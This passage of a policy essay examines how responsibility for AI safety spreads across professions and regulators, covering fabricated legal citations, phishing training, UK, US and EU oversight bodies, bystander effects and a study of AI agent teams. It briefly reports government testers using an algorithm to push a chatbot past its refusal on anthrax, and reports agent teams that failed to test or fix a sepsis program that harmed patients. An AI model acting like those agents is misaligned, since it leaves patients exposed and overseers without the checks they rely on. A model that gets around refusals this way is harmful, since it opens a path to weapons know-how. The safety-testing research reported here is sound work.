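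The experiment was small enough to have missed a modest effect, and it measured what people said they would do. But real decisions involve deadlines and managers, and a code that made no visible difference in a survey without those pressures seems unlikely to make a large difference at work. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that it was still admirable for the ACM to have an up-to-date code.

The researchers also found that participants who already knew a news story about an unethical practice were less willing to engage in it, according to the research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2022). The sample for that comparison was very small, and people who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with. But unlike a general principle, a story about one company's mistake gives developers a specific case they can recognise in their own work.

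### Lawyers and the cases that did not exist

Lawyers provide a much larger test, because almost every way of making a profession responsible already applied to them before the problem began. In most places they must pass an exam, many must take continuing education, and all owe their clients competence. In the United States, the official commentary on that duty has mentioned the risks of technology since 2012. Courts can punish a lawyer who files false statements. The failure is also easy to verify by checking whether the cited case exists.

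In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The story made news around the world, and the programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that it would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the risks of their tools, protect clients' confidential information and verify what the tools produce. Law firm managers must set clear policies on using them. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and state courts and bar authorities decide whether to discipline lawyers who ignore it.

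Invented citations continued to appear in court filings. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Many involve people who had no lawyer and no professional duty. The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted the American entries on 12 October and found 885 with a self-represented person and 587 with a lawyer. The number of cases involving lawyers had risen every year.

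| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI in those years, so the table cannot show whether the average lawyer became more careless. It does show that the number kept growing despite the opinion, the courses and the early fines. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite judges' standing orders, ethics opinions and continuing education. Even specialists make these mistakes. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and submitted quotations that did not exist, although the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When someone pointed out the error, he removed the quotation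 marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place, and the court made him pay $2,500.

### Did sanctions or training turn the trend?

The number of new cases worldwide seems to be falling. Charlotin lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, with 117 so far from the fourth. Some of the fall may not be real, because some decisions take months to reach the list. The list had 712 entries at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting this year's cases from the current total leaves 944 from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added roughly a quarter of those since then.

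If the fall is real, tougher sanctions are one possible cause. Courts have raised penalties after finding that milder ones did not deter, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of tools for detecting false citations. ComplexDiscovery (2026) puts penalties in the first quarter at $145,000. But most penalties are still small. Of the 587 cases involving American lawyers that Vaquill AI counted, 158 had a sum of money attached, with a median of $3,000, and only 116 had a professional sanction.

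An invented example shows why fines of this size may not deter lawyers. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes two hours, which the lawyer could otherwise bill for $600, and one unchecked brief in 200 leads to a fine. With a $3,000 fine, skipping the check costs an average of $15 per brief. Even a $100,000 fine would raise that to only $500. A lawyer who is caught may also lose clients and be publicly embarrassed, but one who believes the tool is reliable will not expect that either. Raising the chance of getting caught to one in ten would raise the average cost of the $3,000 fine to $300 per brief.

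Charlotin himself mostly credits better AI tools. The evidence for this is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that rates of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and many lawyers now use products that search real case law before answering. In an earlier evaluation, such products still gave false information in response to 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models.

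A quarterly count that separated lawyers from self-represented people would help decide between these explanations, because training and professional discipline affect only lawyers, while better tools help everyone. The available figures show no sign that lawyers have improved faster. Lawyers accounted for 509 of 1,345 cases worldwide in April 2026, or 38%, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), and for 39% of American cases in October. The two figures cover different countries, so they could hide a small change.

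Some judges have ordered training as a penalty. Charlotin's list includes a prosecutor in Georgia who received 12 hours of training and a six-month suspension from appearing before the state's supreme court, and a lawyer in California who received four hours and a $1,001 fine. The list does not show whether people who took the courses then checked their citations more carefully.

Courts and bar authorities are now writing narrower rules. A new state court rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California has proposed something similar. According to the ABA Journal, a court in Minneapolis called it "troubling" that a lawyer had failed to check his opponent's citations. Lawyers have a good reason to do so, because finding an invented case can help them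 win. The check is also quick, because the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools that compare citations with real court records, as Hicks (2026) describes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Tools of this kind do not show whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument.

Scientists have the same problem but face less scrutiny. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that the papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented citations. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Scientists have no opponent who gains by looking up every reference, and they are rarely fined.

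### What universal training achieved against phishing

The lawyers' cases cannot show what would have happened without training, but a large trial in another field allows that comparison. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and most large employers train everyone to spot them. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this training on more than 19,500 employees of the hospital system UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months, they sent staff ten simulated phishing campaigns. They randomly assigned employees either to a control group that received no training or to different kinds of "embedded" training, a short lesson that appears when someone falls for a simulated email.

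Embedded training reduced failures by just 1.7%, according to Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short*. Even if that means percentage points, the more generous reading, it is only 17 fewer failures per 1,000 emails. The researchers also found that staff who had recently completed the mandatory annual security course were no less likely to fall for an email than staff who had taken it long before, UC San Diego reports. This result is less certain than the one for embedded training because nobody had randomised the course dates. Over the trial, 56% of employees clicked on at least one phishing link, according to SC Media UK's *Research*.

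The training in this hospital system reached almost everyone but had very little depth. An attacker who needs only one password can still succeed, because among 19,500 people somebody will click. Training everyone makes more sense when each additional error adds harm. If nurses overlook 100 bad triage recommendations a year, training that prevents ten of those oversights does some good.

Phishing and AI errors also differ in ways that could make training people to catch AI errors more or less effective than phishing training. AI errors may be easier to spot because a triage tool, unlike a phishing email, isn't designed to deceive. But the tool is usually right, and a nurse who has seen 50 good recommendations in a row has good reason to check the next one less carefully.

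### Training people to doubt an AI

Evaluations of AI-literacy courses often measure how much people say they learned or how confident they feel. Far fewer test whether graduates catch an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), reports a trial that did, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, while the others scored about 85%.

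Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. But doctors were still prone to following bad advice after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most employers would offer under Article 4. A better test would randomly assign half of a hospital's nurses to take the course, wait three months, and count how often each group corrected planted errors in realistic cases.

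### Would better training do better?

Defenders of training can fairly object that these results come from bad training. Most people in the phishing trial spent a minute or less on the embedded lesson, and many closed the page immediately. The researchers limited their conclusion to training "as commonly deployed today", as quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*. Staff who completed an interactive version were less likely to fall for later phishing emails, but people who choose to finish a lesson are probably more careful to begin with.

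The objection is right in principle, and the password experiments in software security support it. A simple request to store passwords securely made a large difference in those experiments, whereas asking developers to consider the ACM code had no measurable effect. The password request concerned the task being done, while the code covers all of computing and leaves each reader to work out how it applies to a particular decision.

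Rules of that specific kind can change what members of a profession do, as anaesthesia shows. In 1986 Harvard's teaching hospitals published minimum standards for monitoring patients, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the same year. Under the Harvard rules, an anaesthetist had to stay in the operating room throughout and measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. Serious accidents became rarer in the following years. New monitors, including devices that measure blood oxygen, spread at the same time, so the standards account for only part of the improvement. But they described actions that a colleague could see and a chart would record, and malpractice insurers had a strong interest in whether doctors followed them.

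Even a specific rule can fail when everyone has to adopt it at once. A 2009 study of a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after they began using it. Ontario then required its hospitals to report whether they used such checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared death rates at 101 of the province's hospitals before and after they adopted one, and found a fall from 0.71% to 0.65%, small enough to be chance. The eight original hospitals had volunteered and had help introducing the checklist, while some Ontario staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

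So the case for better training is sound, but longer courses aren't enough. People need to practise the particular decision they will face, and somebody has to check afterwards whether they do what they practised. This takes more work than a webinar. A hospital that gives each of its 100 triage nurses four hours of practice a year needs 400 hours of nursing time, plus someone to write realistic cases that contain the tool's actual errors.

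A nursing body could write a rule for AI triage like the anaesthetists' rule. Whenever a tool assigned a patient with chest pain to level 3 or lower, the nurse would retake the patient's blood pressure and record a reason for accepting the recommendation. A supervisor could check those records in an afternoon. But the nursing body would first have to know that the tool underrates chest pain, and few nurses have the testing skills to find that out.

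## One expert body or AI capacity in every regulator

If nurses cannot find out that a triage tool underrates chest pain, a government body could test the tool once on behalf of all hospitals. A medical regulator employs people who know how dangerous it is to keep a patient with chest pain waiting, but perhaps nobody who can examine a machine-learning model. Engineers at a central AI body might discover that the tool ranks patients who walk in as less urgent than those who come by ambulance, but not know whether that is a mistake.

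The choice also depends on what needs testing. Hospitals, banks and schools may all use products built on the same general-purpose model. If a dozen regulators each tested that model for its ability to help someone make a weapon, they would duplicate each other's work, and the developer would probably not give all of them early access. But someone still has to check the hospital itself for faults like the hour-old blood pressure reading.

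### Britain built both

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government left AI regulation to existing regulators, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). These regulators would write their own rules for the sectors they already supervised, according to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, an account of British AI policy, describes this approach as governing AI at the point of use without regulating the technology itself.

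Later that year the government also founded the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI tests the most capable models before and after release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm. A water or transport regulator could hardly justify employing people to do this.

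Having one expert team has also helped Britain get access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and AISI released its findings six days after the announcement.

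### Who got the money and the staff

The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, which it describes as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). That is £80 million a year if the money has to last three years, or £60 million if it has to last four. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

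The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also pay more than most of the civil service, because it adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary of its technical staff. Its adverts in 2025 offered between about £65,000 and £145,000, and at the top of that range the allowance made up more than half of the total. Frontier developers pay far more, but AISI has still hired people from OpenAI and Google.

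Regulators got much less for AI. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build their AI skills. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 regulators whose remits touch on AI, so an equal share would have been about £770,000 each. If a specialist costs £130,000 a year including pension and overheads, each share would pay for about six people for one year.

Three regulators described their position to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said it had around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. Ofcom has perhaps half as many AI specialists as AISI. Most of its money comes from fees on the industries it regulates, and Breeze thought it had the resources to keep up. It oversees about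 150,000 services under Britain's online safety law alone, or about 2,500 for each AI expert.

The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that its budget had been stuck at £17.1 million since 2012, while its duties had grown. She put the real-terms cut at 35% over ten years. AISI's yearly share of the 2025 settlement is about four times the EHRC's whole budget. The EHRC had warned in its response to the white paper that it would need more money to take on the new AI principles, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*. The government later promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before the 2025 Spending Review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC.

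So "capacity in every regulator" describes Ofcom fairly well but hardly describes the EHRC. When a duty is spread across existing regulators, how much each can do depends on its budget, and those budgets reflect decisions ministers made long before AI was a concern.

Stephenson's evidence also shows why the weaker regulators matter. A Home Office study of the facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database found false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9%. Stephenson added that police in London had used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. A central laboratory could measure the algorithm's error rates, but it would not see where police chose to use the technology. In another of her examples, the tax authority tried to use AI to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases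 they had not left for good. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned over the land border from the Republic, so the records showed no return. Someone who knew how people in Northern Ireland travel could have pointed this out without knowing any machine learning.

### Expertise in one place, powers in another

AISI has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. The regulators have legal powers but cannot always use them against AI products. Breeze told the committee that some chatbots and image generators were not clearly covered by online safety law. None of the three regulators can approve or refuse an AI product before it goes on sale.

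The image generator Grok exposed this division. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release testing of models had not prevented Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether voluntary arrangements were still enough. Ofcom was investigating X, the platform on which Grok ran, but could do so only after the images had spread. It would be unfair to blame AISI's expertise, because even an excellent test report changes nothing if the company can ignore it.

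The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) made the same point about AISI more generally in *Guardrails for growth*, published in November. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release or hears about an incident, or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's. The MPs listed ten gaps in British AI safety law, including no legal right of access to models and no power to halt deployment.

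Ministers can also reorganise AISI whenever they like. In July 2026 the government announced that AISI would move from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The move brings its experts closer to decision-makers but leaves AISI more exposed to a change of prime minister. The Bank of England's climate work shrank after ministers rewrote a letter, and AISI has no more legal protection than that work had.

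### The call for an AI regulator

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in its final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many regulators each deal with some of the harms from AI, but none coordinates the work. It also complained that developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often cannot identify the risks. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The government had two months to answer the committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026).

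At the February hearing, committee member Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which can do great good and great damage and have their own regulator in every developed country. Breeze replied that AI might be more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments regulate mainly through the sectors that use it.

Each comparison fits part of the field. Like a medicine, an AI triage tool has a stated use, so a regulator can ask for a trial showing that it works. A general-purpose model has no stated use. A regulator can test whether it will help make anthrax, but cannot run a trial of everything people might do with it. Approval before release could therefore keep some of the most dangerous models off the market, but somebody would still have to supervise the hospitals and benefit offices that use them.

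A new regulator would also need staff, and if it recruited Ofcom's 60 AI experts, Ofcom would still have powers over 150,000 services but would lose the people who understand them. Stephenson told the committee that the government should first give existing regulators enough money to do their work and cooperate. Breeze wanted any coordinating body to delegate matters to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise. Regulators have an obvious interest in saying this, but the staffing problem is real.

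The government has so far put more into its experts than into new law. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024 but had introduced no bill on them by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Parliament gave ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it. In October the government said it would consider using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported, according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

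In a speech that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed inspectors, at first only four for thousands of mills. Narayan told the story in praise of AISI, but the inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, and AISI's staff have no equivalent power.

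### The United States: an officer in every agency

The United States has a senior AI official in each federal agency and a small central testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. The center tests advanced models much as AISI does. It will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to News Times. That is roughly a tenth of AISI's yearly funding, although most leading developers are American.

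In March 2024, the White House told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers within 60 days. An agency could give the title to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, so some chief AI officers resemble champions more than dedicated staff. They oversee their agency's own use of AI. The officer at the health department, for example, keeps a list of the AI systems the department uses and makes sure staff test the risky ones. Regulators such as the FDA supervise the AI products that companies sell to hospitals.

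The Trump administration kept the officers in April 2025 but wanted them to promote AI more actively. The officers can exempt a system from the minimum safety practices for high-impact uses if they explain why in writing and report it to the White House budget office. This weakens their independence, because the same person must increase the agency's use of AI and decide when to waive a safety requirement.

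The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies' lists of AI uses contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Most chief AI officers had not yet taken up their posts. In July 2025, GAO reported that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses for 2024, up from 571 the year before. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The chief AI officers at those 11 agencies therefore had an average of about 100 systems each to oversee.

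The longer lists could mean that agencies used more AI, that they counted it better, or both. Neither audit measured whether an officer had caught a dangerous system or improved one. To find out, auditors could take a random sample of systems from several agencies, have outside specialists test them, and see how many of the serious faults the agency already knew about. Without such a test, the American example shows that a government can create a post in every agency within months, much as supervisors did with climate risk, but not yet that the posts work.

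Members of Congress want a stronger central body. Three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would see far more than AISI does from outside, but they would work every day alongside the people whose models they were judging. Aviation does roughly the reverse, with the regulator letting some of the manufacturers' own employees do checks on its behalf.

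### The European Union: models in Brussels, uses at home

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products and uses built on them and enforce employers' AI-literacy duty. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including engineers, lawyers and policy specialists.

If an Irish hospital used a triage tool built on a large language model, the AI Office would oversee the model and an Irish authority would oversee the tool. If the Irish authority could not finish an investigation because the model's developer withheld information, it could ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Act also creates a panel of independent scientists who can warn the AI Office about dangerous models. National authorities can ask the panel for help with their own cases, sometimes for a fee. British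 law has no equivalent of either arrangement.

In principle this solves much of the British problem, since the body with experts also has powers. The national authorities can draw on both, but they still need staff of their own. The Act requires each country to give them enough people with a deep understanding of AI, and in July 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties doubted that Ireland had done so. It said that without more money, bodies such as the Ombudsman for Children might be unable to protect people from harm caused by AI, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’*. The government had not yet named the regulators for high-risk systems, though the EU has since given Ireland more time by postponing the duties for those systems. A small regulator in Dublin can evidently have the same difficulty as the EHRC, even under a much more detailed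 law.

### Could regulators share their experts?

In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* recommended that regulators share AI expertise through a hub at a politically independent institution. Researchers at the institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, had interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes for the government. The paper describes regulators that lacked knowledge and skills, coordinated too little and struggled to attract and keep specialists. The hub, which regulators would join voluntarily, would train their staff, look for risks that no regulator covered, build common tools and help regulators share people. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* later agreed that some shared capacity might be needed, along with much more money for the regulators themselves.

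An invented example shows how much a pool could save. Suppose each of the 13 regulators has one serious AI case a year that occupies five specialists for three months. If every regulator hires its own team, the country needs 65 specialists, and each team has no serious case for three-quarters of the year. If the cases arrive at random, about three are open at any time on average. A pool of 25 specialists could handle five at once, which would be enough about 92% of the time. At £130,000 per specialist, the pool costs £3.25 million a year and the separate teams cost £8.45 million. The £120 million that the Treasury promised AISI in October would pay for the pool for more than 35 years.

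The example assumes the cases are unrelated. If a fault in one widely used model affected every sector in the same week, all 13 regulators would want the pool at once. One good investigation of the model might serve them all, but the pool could not also visit every kind of organisation that used it.

Hiring is another argument for the pool. AISI's record suggests that a public body can attract specialists if it offers good pay, interesting work and colleagues who understand it. Ofcom's record suggests that a large regulator can do the same. A lone specialist at the EHRC would have none of these advantages, and a salary of £130,000 would take up nearly 1% of its budget. A pool could offer pay similar to AISI's and a variety of cases. It would also stop 13 regulators from bidding against each other for the same few people.

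Voluntary membership is a weakness in the proposal. Ofcom has the most experts, so it has the least need to borrow any and little reason to join. The regulators that most need the pool can contribute almost nothing to it. Central funding would solve this problem, provided that small regulators were guaranteed a share of the specialists' time. Without that guarantee, a scandal at a large regulator could occupy all the specialists for months.

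The hub would also need a host institution. The Turing Institute's researchers wanted an established centre of AI expertise, which would describe their own institute. But in July 2025 the science secretary proposed that the institute shift its focus to defence and national security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). AISI has the experts and the pay scale, but it is part of the prime minister's office, so it has little political independence. When ministers renamed it in 2025, they also said that it would not focus on bias, which is what the EHRC needs help with. A separate unit, with its own budget and a duty to serve all the regulators, looks like the better choice, even if it borrows AISI's tools and pay rules.

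Regulators might also get outside expertise at the companies' expense. William Malcolm of the ICO told the human rights committee that a new law would let the ICO require a third-party technical report and make the company pay for it. A regulator with a tiny budget could get a thorough test this way if Parliament gave it the same power. But it would still need at least one person who knew enough to suspect a problem, ask for the right test and notice an evasive answer. One such person at each of the 13 regulators would cost about £1.7 million a year. With the pool, the total would be about £5 million, well below the cost of 13 separate teams.

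## How a shared duty gets diluted

If each of Britain's 13 AI-related regulators employed one person who could recognise a faulty model, all 13 might notice the same fault and each assume another had reported it. Staff may also neglect a shared duty because their managers judge them on something else, or reduce it to a form they fill in without thinking. An organisation may relabel work it was already doing, so that its reports show a large effort while nobody does anything new.

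A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Appointing one responsible person helps when everyone is waiting for someone else, but it won't give that person time for the job or correct misleading accounts.

### Waiting for somebody else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes the waiting problem as a game. Several people notice the same problem at once. If at least one acts, they all gain a benefit *b*, but each person who acts loses an amount *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything. Each person decides without knowing what the others will do.

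Suppose ten nurses notice that a triage tool has started to underrate chest pain. Reporting it takes an hour of paperwork, and each nurse values a fix five times as much as that hour, so *c/b* is 0.2. Each nurse would report the fault if they knew nobody else would, but would skip the paperwork if they knew a colleague would report it.

An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody can improve on alone. If the nurses all think alike and cannot coordinate, the game has one equilibrium in which they all behave the same way, each reporting with the same probability. Reporting and waiting must then be equally good for each nurse, since otherwise they would all choose the better option. Call the probability that a nurse stays silent *q*. Reporting is worth *b − c*. Waiting is worth *b* unless the other *N* − 1 nurses all stay silent, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). The two are equal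 when

*b − c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N*−1)), which gives *q* = (*c/b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

The chance that all *N* nurses stay silent is *q*^*N*, or (*c/b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

| Nurses who notice the fault | Chance that a given nurse reports it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% |

Each extra nurse makes the others so much less willing to report that the group becomes less likely to produce any report. Making reports easier to file helps. If the hospital replaced the hour of paperwork with a six-minute form, *c/b* would fall to 0.02, and the chance that all ten nurses stayed silent would fall from 17% to about 1%.

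The game also has equilibria in which exactly one person acts and everyone else relies on that person. In these equilibria, the task always gets done without duplicated effort, but people can rarely reach one without agreeing on who will act. A hospital can settle that by naming the charge nurse, who then has a reason to report the fault, knowing that nobody else will. This guarantees a report in the game, but in a real ward the fault can still go unreported if the charge nurse is away, misses it or is afraid to report it. The hospital should therefore also name a deputy.

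People sometimes work out who should act without being told. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) analysed the choices of 301 German students who played for small sums of money. In some pairs, acting cost one player 10 points and the other 50, with 100 points at stake. Of these players, 95% of those with the low cost acted, compared with 19% of those with the high cost. A smaller advantage in a larger group made almost no difference. When acting cost one player 40 points and the other four 50, only 30% of the lower-cost players acted, compared with 28% of players in groups where acting cost everyone 50. A nurse who knows slightly more about AI than four colleagues will probably not become the person who reports its faults unless somebody explicitly assigns the job.

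The students also acted more often than the equilibrium predicts. In groups of five with equal costs, 28% acted, compared with a predicted 16%. At the observed rates, nobody would act in about 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, so larger groups still did slightly worse.

### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

Diekmann's game was partly a way to explain a famous experiment that Darley and Latané ran at New York University and reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat alone in small rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. Then one of the other speakers, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. The students could not hear how anyone else reacted. Some thought they were the only listener, while others thought one or four more people were listening.

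| People listening, as the student believed | Students who went for help before the voice cut out | Chance that at least one listener would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The last column applies the formula that Darley and Latané used for whole groups, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that one person helps and *n* is the number of people, assuming they decide independently. Each student was much less likely to help in a large group, but the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure hardly changed. Help came later in larger groups. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had helped about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have helped. The values in the last column may be so similar partly by luck, since each condition had only 13 or 26 students.

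Students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected what they did. If people cannot detect this effect in themselves, a staff survey with the question "Do you feel responsible for AI safety?" won't detect it either. The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

Bystanders can be much more helpful in real emergencies. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2019), studied 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. On average, 16 bystanders were present and almost four intervened, for example by pulling an aggressor away or making calming gestures. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

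This counts against the game's prediction that a larger group is more likely to fail. It does not refute the experiment, because most of the bystanders on the street did nothing, even though the victims usually got help. The researchers could not vary the size of the crowds, and they counted all attempts to help, including those that failed. But the recordings are better evidence of how bystanders respond to a street fight than a staged seizure is.

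An AI fault in a hospital is usually more like the seizure on the intercom than the fight in the street. Everyone in a street can recognise a fight and see whether anybody has stepped in, but a nurse who doubts a level 3 cannot see whether a colleague has already reported the same problem. A list of open reports that all staff can read would help a little. Neither the list nor more untrained people would help with faults that nobody on the ward can recognise.

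### AI agents that stay within their own task

Researchers can reorganise a team of AI agents 30 times to see which arrangement catches the most faults, which they can seldom do with a company. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents used 400 synthetic patient records to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked that it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

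In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than those built by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, or about 16 more missed among the test's 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was around 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from a team's results on a different task.

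The study attributes much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had found it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about four points. On the recommender task, the behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

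Several common remedies did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task. These included having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and requiring them to refer concerns to the manager agent. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety, which is close to saying "safety is everyone's job", did not work reliably either.

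Naming one of the eight coding agents as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for making sure the finished program was safe, and it could change any file. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, though the effect was uneven for two of the five models. A safety document from the manager agent raised the share by 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they did not test more often. Using both raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.

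These results are limited even as evidence about AI. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the study's four authors work. The study also used one of its five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the transcripts and judge which agents had tested, found or fixed a problem. The model already had each program's results when it made these judgments. The two goals conflicted, so the safer programs cost more, and a hospital with a fixed budget might not have preferred them.

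People may not respond in the same way. The nine agents were copies of one model and shared its blind spots, whereas a team of nurses and engineers has varied training. Developers train agents to keep to their instructions, so an agent told to write one module may leave the rest alone for that reason rather than because it expects another agent to act. People also get tired and worry about their careers, but they can ask a colleague over lunch whether anyone has tested the whole system.

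The result for the safety lead may be the least likely to apply to people. An agent whose instructions give it authority over every file follows those instructions. A human safety lead may have a manager who wants the product released, colleagues who ignore emails and a second job that takes up most of the week. Foreign aid agencies have decades of experience with people in that position.

### Gender equality as everyone's business

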